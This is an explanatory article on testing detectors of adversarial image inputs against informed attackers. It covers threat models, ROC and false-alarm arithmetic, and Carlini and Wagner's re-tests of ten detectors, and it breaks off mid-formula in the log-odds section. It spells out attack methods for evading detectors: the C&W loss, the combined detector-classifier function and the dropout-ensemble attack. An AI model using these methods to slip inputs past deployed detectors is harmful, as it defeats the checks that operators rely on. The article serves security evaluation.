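# Testing detectors of adversarial inputs against attackers who know about them

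## What a detector of adversarial inputs does and how its success is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph. The attacker alters its pixel values by amounts that people do not notice, and a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build classifiers that label such inputs correctly, and have succeeded only in part. A detector instead flags an input, or a series of queries, as probably adversarial. The system then refuses to give a label, which is called rejection, and usually hands the case to a fallback such as a human reviewer. Many detectors have been published with detection rates above 90%, but many of these failed once other researchers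 attacked the detector and the classifier together. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detectors they re-tested.

Carlini and Wagner call an input x′ adversarial if it is close to a natural input x but the classifier gives it a different label. In the targeted version, the attacker also chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should give. Researchers measure closeness in several ways. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen distance. An L∞ budget of 8/255, common in tests on small images, lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

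### How gradient descent finds an adversarial example

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction. An attacker also uses the gradient, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss for the correct label.

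The simplest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, add to the image the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image and y its true label. Each pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever way hurts more. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, their network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. So a designer cannot simply treat low confidence as the warning sign.

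They explain that such small changes suffice because their effects add up across many input values. Suppose a unit in the network sums n input values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an ε of 8/255 shifts the sum by about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

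Stronger attacks take many small steps. Projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as arguably the most widely used attack of this family, recomputes the gradient after each step and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever it has strayed outside. Carlini and Wagner's own attack looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of fixing a budget. It minimises

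‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where ℓ falls as the target label's score overtakes the scores of the others. A search over values of c settles how much weight to give the wrong label against staying close. Nothing restricts ℓ to the classifier, and an attacker who knows about a detector can add a term for it.

### Why designers turned to detection

The direct defense is adversarial training, in which the designer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their MNIST network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Progress has been slow against stronger attacks on harder images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the models' mean accuracy under attack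 was 53.44%. The most robust model reached 75.28%, compared with 93.6% on unaltered images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small study in which people did better, with about 90% accuracy on attacked images. They fell short of 100% because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fitted their original label.

When Carlini and Wagner surveyed the field in 2017, they found no defense that classified adversarial examples correctly, and they gave that difficulty as the reason recent work had turned to detecting them. Detection also seemed easier, because the system does not have to work out the right answer. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed that a face-recognition system verifying someone's identity could call for a human check when it detects a possible attack, and that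 a semi-autonomous machine could switch off its autonomous mode and warn the operator. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, make the same case for medical diagnosis, where a model could request further tests, and for a car, which could come to a controlled stop. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the fallback is available and practical, and that detecting an attack is easier than classifying the input correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, later challenged the second assumption with a theorem.

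### Single-input detectors, stateful detectors and built-in rejection

Metzen and colleagues' design is typical of detectors that judge each input on its own. They train a classifier as usual, generate an adversarial example from every training image, and freeze the classifier's weights. A small second network then branches off from one of the classifier's inner layers and learns to tell the originals from the altered copies. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the input is adversarial. Other single-input detectors replace the second network with a statistical test on the pixels or on the classifier's internal activations.

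A stateful detector stores past queries and compares each new one with them. It can detect an attacker who has no access to the gradient and has to estimate it by sending many near-copies of one image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the parts that such a system adds to the classifier: a feature extractor, which reduces each query to a compact description; a store of past queries; and a similarity threshold. A query that the detector judges too similar to a stored one is called a collision, and the system can respond by rejecting the query or banning the account. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), the extractor is a neural network trained to place rotated or shifted copies of an image close together, and the detector flags a query when its mean distance to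 its nearest stored neighbours is too small. Ordinary customers can also trigger the detector because, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out, successive stills from a surveillance camera are near-copies too.

A classifier with built-in rejection can output "no answer", usually written ⊥, instead of a label. The idea long predates adversarial examples. *ATRO* (2020), which applies it to adversarial training, traces it to work by Chow in 1957 and assigns a penalty c to each rejection. The value of c is between 0 and one half, because above that, guessing between two labels would carry a lower expected penalty than rejecting. Laidlaw and Feizi's simplest version rejects any input too near a decision boundary, where the label changes. Natural images tend to lie far from the boundary of a robust classifier, while adversarial examples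 tend to lie just past it. They also train a network to learn its labels and its rejection region together, so there is no separate detector to attack.

A classifier with a single-input detector and a classifier with built-in rejection both return either a label or a refusal for each input, so the same measurements apply to both. A stateful detector's answer also depends on earlier inputs, so Chen and colleagues count how many times the system detects the attacker before an attack succeeds. This count is also the number of accounts the attacker uses up.

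### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew about the detector. Carlini and Wagner use three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and builds adversarial examples against the classifier alone, which is called a detector-unaware attack. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector (a white-box setting) and designs an adaptive attack, meaning one tailored to the defense after the designer has fixed it. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the designer trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

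The perfect-knowledge attacker wants an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through, and a search for both at once is a joint attack. Metzen and colleagues wrote one down themselves. In place of the classifier's loss the attacker raises

(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det,

where J_cls measures the classifier's error on the true label, J_det measures the detector's error on an altered image, and σ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4 the detector they had trained only on detector-unaware attacks performed close to chance, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%.

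Adversarial examples built against one model often fool another, even one trained on different data. The limited-knowledge attacker relies on this transfer. They train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and send the results to the real system. Carlini and Wagner consider testing against this attacker worthwhile only if the detector has stopped the zero-knowledge attacker and failed against the perfect-knowledge one. A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attack needs no further testing, and one that stops the perfect-knowledge attacker will also stop the limited-knowledge one.

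Many commercial classifiers run on a company's servers, and outsiders can only send inputs and read the answers. Chen and colleagues designed their stateful detector for this black-box setting, and they assume the strict version, in which the classifier returns a label without a confidence score. One attack of this kind starts from an image that already has the wrong label and gradually moves it towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise, while keeping the wrong label. At each stage, the attack queries many nearby points to estimate which way to go. The detector looks for these clusters of queries. A transfer attack built entirely offline produces no such clusters, and Chen and colleagues state that their method cannot detect it.

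### Rates, thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag inputs whose scores fall beyond a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. Moving the threshold to flag more inputs raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

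A deployed detector runs at one threshold, its operating point, which testers specify by its false-positive rate. The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. For example, two detectors could both have an AUC of 0.95 even though one catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms and the other catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 5%, then catches everything. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first is useful and the second is worthless. Plain accuracy is misleading in a similar way, so Carlini and Wagner ask designers to report at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

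A false-positive rate of even 1% can be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are attacks, and that its detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 or 10 of the attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 99,990 ordinary inputs, producing about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person has to spend two minutes checking each alarm, the alarms take about 34 hours of work a day. Published figures can obscure this problem. Metzen and colleagues report "detectability", which is the detector's accuracy on a test set in which exactly half the images are adversarial. The detector in the example would score 97% on such a set, and 99 of every 100 alarms would be genuine. Chen and colleagues set their threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%,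 compared with about 5% in some earlier work, and add that real use may require an even lower rate. In the example, a rate of 0.1% would still produce about 100 false alarms a day.

The false-positive rate depends on the detector and on the ordinary traffic. The true-positive rate depends on the attack as well, so a rate measured against one attack says little about the next. A second illustration, with invented figures for a single system, shows how far apart two tests can lie:

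| Attack | Attacked inputs | Misclassified | Flagged among the misclassified | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector-unaware | 1,000 | 900 | 855 (95%) | 45 |
| Adaptive | 1,000 | 800 | 80 (10%) | 720 |

The adaptive attack fools the classifier less often than the other attack, because it gives up some strength to avoid detection. But it fools the classifier without being detected 16 times as often. A tester who looked only at the classifier's accuracy would wrongly rank the adaptive attack as the weaker one.

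### Robust accuracy with detection

What is wanted is one number for the classifier and the detector together, under the worst attack that the budget allows. Let f(x) be the system's answer to x, either a label or ⊥, and let d be the chosen distance. Robust accuracy with detection at budget ε is

Pr [ f(x) = y, and f(x̂) ∈ {y, ⊥} for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ],

where the probability runs over inputs x with true labels y, drawn from the data the system will meet. Tramèr defines the complement, the robust risk with detection. An input counts in the system's favour only if the system labels the clean version correctly and then, for every change within the budget, either keeps the right label or refuses. One altered copy that draws a wrong label and no flag is enough to lose the point.

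Because the definition says "for every", a test with any particular attack gives only an upper bound on the system's robust accuracy with detection. If the 1,000 inputs in the table are each an altered copy of a different, randomly drawn test image, the detector-unaware attack puts that bound at about 95.5%. The adaptive attack lowers it to 28%, and a better attack might lower it further.

When designers publish only separate rates, readers can still roughly bound the robust risk with detection, though an AUC alone gives no useful bound. Tramèr's upper bound on this risk is the sum of the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the error rate on clean inputs. If these are 1%, 5% and 5%, robust accuracy with detection is at least 89%, provided that the 5% of missed attacks holds for the worst attack and not just for the ones the designer tried.

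Under the condition f(x) = y, rejecting a clean input is an error. Without this condition the measure would be useless, because a system that rejects every input never gives an attacker a wrong label. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that a classifier that always abstains has an adversarial error of 0% and a natural error of 100%. Any detector can move some way towards that extreme by tightening its threshold, but each additional clean input it rejects then counts as an error.

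Robust accuracy with detection, however, does not penalize a defense for rejecting inputs that differ only slightly from clean ones. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a defense called CCAT. On MNIST, CCAT reached 75.50% robust accuracy with detection at an L∞ budget of ε = 0.4 while rejecting only 1.82% of clean images. For 99.30% of the test images, it also rejected some change no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of the budget. The paper gives the example of a car that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may not know how to react, and someone has to step in, so an attacker who only wants to stop the car has succeeded without causing a wrong label. The paper proposes reporting a curve over a fraction α between 0 and 1 instead of one number. A rejection counts as an error if the change is smaller than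 α·ε and is allowed if the change is larger. At α = 0 the result is robust accuracy with detection, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy, where every rejection is an error.

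## Ten detectors re-tested in 2017

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner collected the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect adversarial examples, which together described ten defenses. Three train a second neural network, or an extra output of the classifier, to recognise adversarial inputs. Three use principal component analysis, two run statistical tests on how the images are distributed, and two blur the image or add randomness to the classifier. Seven had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. They tested on MNIST, where their classifier labelled 99.4% of clean digits correctly, and on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 91.5%.

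### The C&W attack and its loss

All the re-tests use Carlini and Wagner's own search for the nearest adversarial example, usually called the C&W attack. The loss ℓ, which the constant c weighs against the squared distance from the original image, is

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here t is the label the attacker wants, and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, the raw score that the network later converts into a probability. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If these are 10 and 7, the loss is 3, and gradient descent changes the image to reduce it. Once the target's logit is the highest by κ, the loss stops falling, and only the distance term still acts, moving the image back towards the original. With κ = 0, the result is only just misclassified. A larger κ gives a high-confidence adversarial example, which is further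 from the original but more likely to fool other models too.

The loss uses logits rather than probabilities because c has to balance the loss against the distance. During the search, probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude, while logits usually vary over about one, so no single value of c would work throughout with probabilities. One of Carlini and Wagner's attacks later failed for this reason.

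The attack changes an image as much as it needs to, so success rates near 100% are common and the size of the change is more informative. Carlini and Wagner report this as the mean L2 distance between the original images and their adversarial versions. For their unprotected MNIST network, the distance was 2.05, which, spread evenly over an image's 784 pixels, is a change of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding distance in one of their tests was 0.169, which, spread evenly, is less than one step per colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A useful detector would force the attacker to change the image so much that a person could see the difference.

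### Second networks

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, added a class for adversarial examples to the classifier, which made eleven classes for MNIST's ten digits. They trained an ordinary model, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained a new model on a mixture of two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial images. The new model assigned to the extra class 99.9% of examples from one-step gradient attacks and 83.8% of those from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters a limited number of pixels, choosing those that most favour the target class.

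Grosse and colleagues attacked the retrained model directly, so these were white-box tests, but the attacks were weak. One result already suggested that the detector recognised particular attacks more than adversarial examples in general. A model trained only on one-step examples flagged 9.6% of JSMA examples and misclassified the other 90.4%.

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. This detector was over 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In what they called a second-round attack, they altered the adversarial images again to get them past the detector. It still flagged every one, and they concluded that it was robust. It also flagged nearly all clean images altered in the same way, but they did not regard this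 as a problem because their aim was to block adversarial images.

The detector had probably learned to recognise the marks of a gradient-sign step, which would also explain both results. The second round used the same family of steps as the first, so adding another step to hide the first would only leave new marks. The detector was also sensitive to step size. Trained on CIFAR-10 examples with ε = 0.03, it caught 99.97% of new examples of that size but 0.3% of examples with ε = 0.01. Metzen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their detector, which generalised from small perturbations to large ones but poorly from large to small.

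Carlini and Wagner retrained both detectors on examples from their own, stronger attack. On MNIST, the detectors worked well against an attacker who did not know about them. Grosse's caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples and classified half of the rest correctly, and Gong's caught 98%. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught 70% of the attacks but also flagged 40% of the clean images.

Then they attacked with full knowledge of the detector. Grosse's detector is part of the classifier, so they could run the C&W attack unchanged on the retrained network. The attack succeeded every time, and the mean distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, which corresponds to an increase in the average change per pixel from 0.07 to 0.08.

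Gong's design has two separate networks, and the attack needs a single set of scores. Carlini and Wagner built one by adding an "adversarial" class to the classifier's N ordinary classes. With Z_F for the classifier's logits and Z_D for the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image, the combined function is

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N, and
G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ, with n = N.

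Suppose the attacker's target class has the top logit, 10. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 10 = 15, which is higher than the target's score, so G labels the image adversarial. If the detector's logit is −0.5, the extra class scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the image passes with the attacker's label. (This arithmetic requires the top logit to be positive.) The attacker then replaces Z with G in the loss. In the flagged case the loss is 15 − 10 = 5, so the search continues even though the classifier is already wrong. The loss reaches zero only when the target scores higher than every other ordinary class and the adversarial class, so the existing attack can be used to fool the classifier and evade the detector together.

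The multiplication keeps the extra score on the same scale as the other logits and makes G mostly linear, so the search can use one value of c throughout. Using G, the attack beat Gong's detector every time at a mean distance of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the informed attacks on both detectors raised the distance by less than 5%.

Keeping the detector secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained one copy of Grosse's model on each half, and attacked the second copy using only the first. The attack worked 98% of the time, the same rate as between two unprotected models. The adversarial images were at a distance of 5.3 from the originals, compared with 5.1 without the defense.

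The third design in this group, by Metzen and colleagues, reads the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of one-step and JSMA attacks on CIFAR-10. When an attacker unaware of the detector used the C&W attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of attacks and flagged 28% of clean images. They found the detector difficult to train and sensitive to its training settings, so a more skilful rebuild might have done somewhat better. The informed attack, again using G, evaded the detector completely. The mean distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227, but the larger distance is still only about one step out of 255 per colour value.

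Metzen and colleagues had argued that an attacker would rarely have access to the detector, because the system uses its output only internally. Carlini and Wagner tested this with two detectors trained on separate halves of the data. On MNIST, 84% of the examples that evaded one also evaded the other, and high-confidence examples raised this to 98% but required 28% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner describe training their copy of the detector in the same way as Gong's, on a fixed set of examples. They did not test another version that Metzen and colleagues had proposed, which trains against joint attacks generated afresh in each round. Its accuracy stayed above 70% against Metzen and colleagues' own joint attack.

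Carlini and Wagner judged that using a second neural network to detect adversarial examples was the least effective of the approaches they tested. The second network is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. Researchers still use the design, which can also wrongly reject clean data. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of physics data, a detector trained on simulated events passed only about 80% of clean events at strict thresholds and flagged some real, unaltered measurements as adversarial.

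### Principal components

Principal component analysis describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered from those that account for the most variation among the training images to those that account for the least. The last patterns contribute almost nothing to the visible differences between images. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that these patterns have unusual weight in adversarial images, and proposed using this to detect such images.

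Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST. They averaged the size of each of the 784 components over clean images and over adversarial ones, and found that the early components matched but the late ones differed substantially. They traced the difference to the pixels around the border, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST because each digit sits in the middle of its frame. The last components describe mainly those pixels, and the final 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. A typical attack changes pixels everywhere, and the detector picked up the faint traces of grey it left along the border. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.

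An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the border. Carlini and Wagner went further and restricted the attack to the first k components, leaving the later ones unchanged. The detector did not flag the resulting inputs.

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, found a similar problem with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They applied principal component analysis to a layer inside the classifier and found that some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean on the late components. A detector based on this was more than 99% accurate. They abandoned it because the late components hardly affect the classification, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the evidence without weakening the attack.

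Li and Li instead proposed a detector that examines every convolutional layer. Each filter in a layer produces a small image of where it responds, and the detector summarises these images by their extremes, percentiles and principal components. A chain of simple classifiers, one per layer, then classifies the summaries. Li and Li argued that the summaries have no usable gradient, so gradient attacks could not target the detector.

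Carlini and Wagner did not need to settle that argument, because the detector failed even against an attacker who made no attempt to evade it. On MNIST, the first classifier in the chain caught 62% of C&W examples and flagged 37% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and flagged 40%. They report that the whole chain flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but these two figures may reflect their rebuild more than the original design. Carlini and Wagner describe a chain that rejects an image if any stage flags it, so false alarms accumulate. In Li and Li's description, an image counts as adversarial only if every stage flags it, so each added stage reduces both false alarms and detections. Under that rule, five independent stages as good as the first MNIST one would flag 0.7% of clean images and only 9% of the attacks, so the detector looks weak under either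 rule.

Bhagoji and colleagues trained a small network on only the first K principal components of each image, which forces an attacker to change the components that matter. The system never rejects an input, so it is a detector only in a loose sense. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions, with K between 9 and 784. Fooling the best one, with K = 25, took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the version that kept every component. But both were fully connected networks, which ignore the layout of the pixels, and almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defense was harder to fool and more accurate. To check whether the type of network was hiding a real benefit, Carlini and Wagner reduced each image to its first components, converted the result back into an image, and trained a convolutional network on these images. It was no more robust than one trained on the originals.

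### Distribution tests

Grosse's paper contained a second proposal, which asks whether a whole batch of images is adversarial. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of images differ. The measure considers a family of functions f, each of which assigns a number to an image, and takes the largest gap that any of them produces between the averages of the two sets:

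MMD = sup_f [ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yⱼ) ].

Two sets of images from the same source should have a small MMD. To set a threshold, the tester pools the images, splits them at random into two new sets, and recomputes the MMD, repeating this many times. If the original sets give a larger value than at least 95% of the random splits, the tester concludes that they come from different sources.

Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial examples must come from a different distribution than the one a model had learned, since otherwise the model would classify them correctly. They reasoned that a statistical test with enough samples could not be misled. On MNIST, the test succeeded in all 200 repetitions with 50 one-step examples or 100 JSMA examples. The MMD from the training set was higher for attacks that changed the images more. It was 0.105 for natural test images, 0.603 for one-step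 attacks with ε = 0.275, and only 0.14 for JSMA, which changed about 20 pixels. For an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image, it was 0.1, and 500 examples were not enough to detect the attack.

The C&W attack looks for the smallest change that works, so it should be hard for such a test to detect. Carlini and Wagner found no significant difference on MNIST with 100 images, or on CIFAR-10 with the entire test set of 10,000. The theoretical argument may still be correct, but it gives no limit on how many adversarial images the defender must collect before the test works. Even a successful test would not identify which images in the batch to reject. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests will not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. Their evidence is strongest for tests like this one, which compare the pixels directly.

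Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compared images by the classifier's internal activations instead. Their method, kernel density estimation, checks whether an image resembles the training images of the class that the classifier has assigned to it. For an image x with predicted label t, the density is

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² ),

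where the sum runs over the training images s with label t, φ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. If an attacker makes a picture of a cat count as a truck, its activations should still lie some way from those of real trucks. The density is then low, and the detector flags the picture.

On MNIST, the method detected the C&W attack when the attacker did not know about the detector. It failed on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner compared each image with its adversarial version to see why. In 80% of cases the adversarial version had the higher density, which means that by this measure it was more typical of its new class than the original was of its own. No threshold could therefore have made the detector work.

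Feinman and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. They too had used a C&W attack on CIFAR-10, and 92.4% of their adversarial examples had a lower density than the originals. But their version of the attack minimises the number of changed pixels, while the re-test's version minimises L2 distance. Their examples lay at a mean L2 distance of 2.70 from the originals, more than ten times as far as those from the re-test's attacks on unprotected CIFAR-10 networks. The classifiers also differed. Both results can be true, in which case the low density came from a particular kind of large perturbation and is not a general property of adversarial examples.

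To beat the detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss term,

ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − m , 0 ),

where m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The term disappears once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training set. They ran the attack in two stages, first finding an image that fooled the classifier and then adjusting it until it also passed the detector, which let them choose a separate c for each stage. It worked, at a mean distance of 3.81 instead of 2.05. At that distance people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit. The attacker did not need the defender's data: an attack that estimated the density from 5% of the training set, while the defender used the other 95%, succeeded at the same distance.

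### Blurring and dropout

Li and Li also suggested replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it before classifying the image. Like Bhagoji's method, this is meant to recover the right label, not to flag adversarial inputs. When the attacker didn't know about the blur, it undid 80% of low-confidence C&W examples on MNIST, and high-confidence examples needed three times the distortion to survive it. But averaging is a fixed calculation that a convolutional layer can perform, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as the network's first layer and attacked the whole. This informed attack needed no greater mean distance than an attack on the network without the blur.

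The last detector relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Feinman and colleagues left dropout on after training and ran each image through the network many times. A clean image should get much the same answer whichever units are off, while an adversarial example may depend on particular units and get varying answers. With F_r(x) for the vector of class probabilities on one random run, and L runs in all, the uncertainty is

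U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) Σ F_r(x) ‖².

If every run gives the first of two classes a probability of 1, both terms equal 1 and U is 0. If half the runs instead give the second class a probability of 1, the first term is still 1, but the average vector is (0.5, 0.5), whose squared length is 0.5, so U is 0.5. The detector flags the image when U exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.02, it caught 96% of one-step and JSMA attacks on MNIST with a false-positive rate below 1%. It also caught 75% of C&W attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it.

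Carlini and Wagner began their informed attack with the method that had beaten the second networks. They used G again, replacing the detector's logit with U(x) − τ, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

The loss function caused the problem. U depends on the network's probabilities and not on its logits, so again no single value of c worked throughout the search, and gradient descent rarely found a successful example even though such examples existed. The search also had little room. With a top logit of 10, the extra class scores 11 when U is 0.12, and the detector flags the image. The extra class still scores 9.8 when U is 0 and the network is completely certain, so its score for any acceptable image must fall within a band only 0.2 wide.

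For the second attempt they dropped U from the loss. They drew K sets of random choices about which units to switch off, which gave K fixed networks, and applied the ordinary C&W loss to all of them together:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓ_Zⱼ(x′), for j = 1 to K.

If enough of these networks give an image the target label, any other randomly drawn network very probably will too. Their answers then agree, so U is small and the detector lets the image through, even though the attack never computed U. This version of the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

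The weakness was already visible in Feinman and colleagues' own data. They tested an iterative attack in two forms, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the first form raised the uncertainty in 83.4% of the images and the second in only 4.0%, because an adversarial example far inside the wrong class gets the same wrong answer on nearly every run. The density fell in 98.8% of the images from the second form, so Feinman and colleagues combined uncertainty and density in one detector. Carlini and Wagner attacked the two scores separately. The combination would probably have helped little on CIFAR-10, where the density rose for most of their examples, but it might have helped more on MNIST, where each score alone had made the attack noticeably harder.

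Both attempts on the dropout detector were white-box attacks by the same people. If they had stopped after the first, the detector would have seemed to block most informed attackers. An attack can fail because no adversarial examples exist within reach, or only because the loss guided gradient descent poorly, and the detection rate alone does not distinguish the two. Gong and colleagues' second-round attack has the same ambiguity. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask designers to attack a detector with a strong iterative method and a loss suited to that detector. They found that the most obvious loss often made a defense look much stronger than it was.

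Dropout made the attacker's work harder. On MNIST the mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but this is still invisible, at roughly five steps out of 255 per colour value. Carlini and Wagner attribute the increase to randomness. The attacker cannot know which units will be off, so they have to find an image that works on all the likely variants, which is much like attacking a model they cannot inspect. On CIFAR-10, examples that transfer to an unseen model already needed about four times the usual distortion. When Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker without access to the defended MNIST network, 90% of the examples built on a substitute transferred, and 98% did at a distance of 4.23. They called dropout the only one of the ten defenses they had not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction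 for further work.

### The tally and the limits of small images

Carlini and Wagner counted six of the ten defenses as much less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers who did not know about them. Against attackers who did know, they counted five that added no robustness, three that added a little, and two that helped only on simple datasets. Dropout fits these categories poorly, because its fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 is more than a little and CIFAR-10 is the harder of the two datasets. The count reflects that no defense forced the attacker to make a visible change on CIFAR-10.

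Two researchers judged what counted as "visible" by looking at sample images, and the distances are averages. We cannot tell from a mean of 2.26, for example, how many digits an attacker could alter within a distance of 1.5, so we cannot calculate robust accuracy with detection at a stated budget from these results. The results are enough to refute the claim that a detector stops informed attackers on these images, but they are less useful for ranking the detectors that raised the distance.

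Results on MNIST also predicted results on CIFAR-10 poorly. Kernel density estimation was among the strongest defenses on MNIST but did not work on CIFAR-10. The principal-component signal disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images lack MNIST's blank borders. Dropout, however, detected more attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST when the attacker did not know about the detector. There is no simple way to adjust a result on one dataset to predict the result on the other.

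The re-test did not include ImageNet, although Li and Li had designed their layer statistics for ImageNet photographs, whose filter outputs contain many more pixels to summarise than those of a 32 × 32 picture. Carlini and Wagner reply that earlier work had found ImageNet classifiers even easier to attack. That is plausible, because small changes add up over more input values, but it concerns only the classifier. Their experiments did not test whether the detector would also be easier to evade on large photographs.

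## The log-odds detector and the weakness of authors' own adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no designers tested their defenses against informed attackers in 2017, but one third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined, even though the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. The designers' attacks had been too weak or of the wrong kind. One of the thirteen defenses is a detector that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann published in 2019. Two groups broke it independently, and their analyses explain why the designers' own attack had failed.

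### Adding noise and comparing the scores

Roth and colleagues' detector adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores change. They expected noise to have little effect on the scores of an ordinary image, but to move those of an adversarial example back towards the true class by partly undoing a change fitted closely to one picture. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, confirmed this for a standard attack, finding that the true class became the most likely one again over a range of noise levels.

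Let z(x)ᵢ be the logit for class i and y the class that the classifier predicts. The gap Δᵢ(x) = z(x)ᵢ − z(x)_y is negative for every other class i. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, which is why the method is called a log-odds test. The detector computes the average shift in this gap under noise δ,

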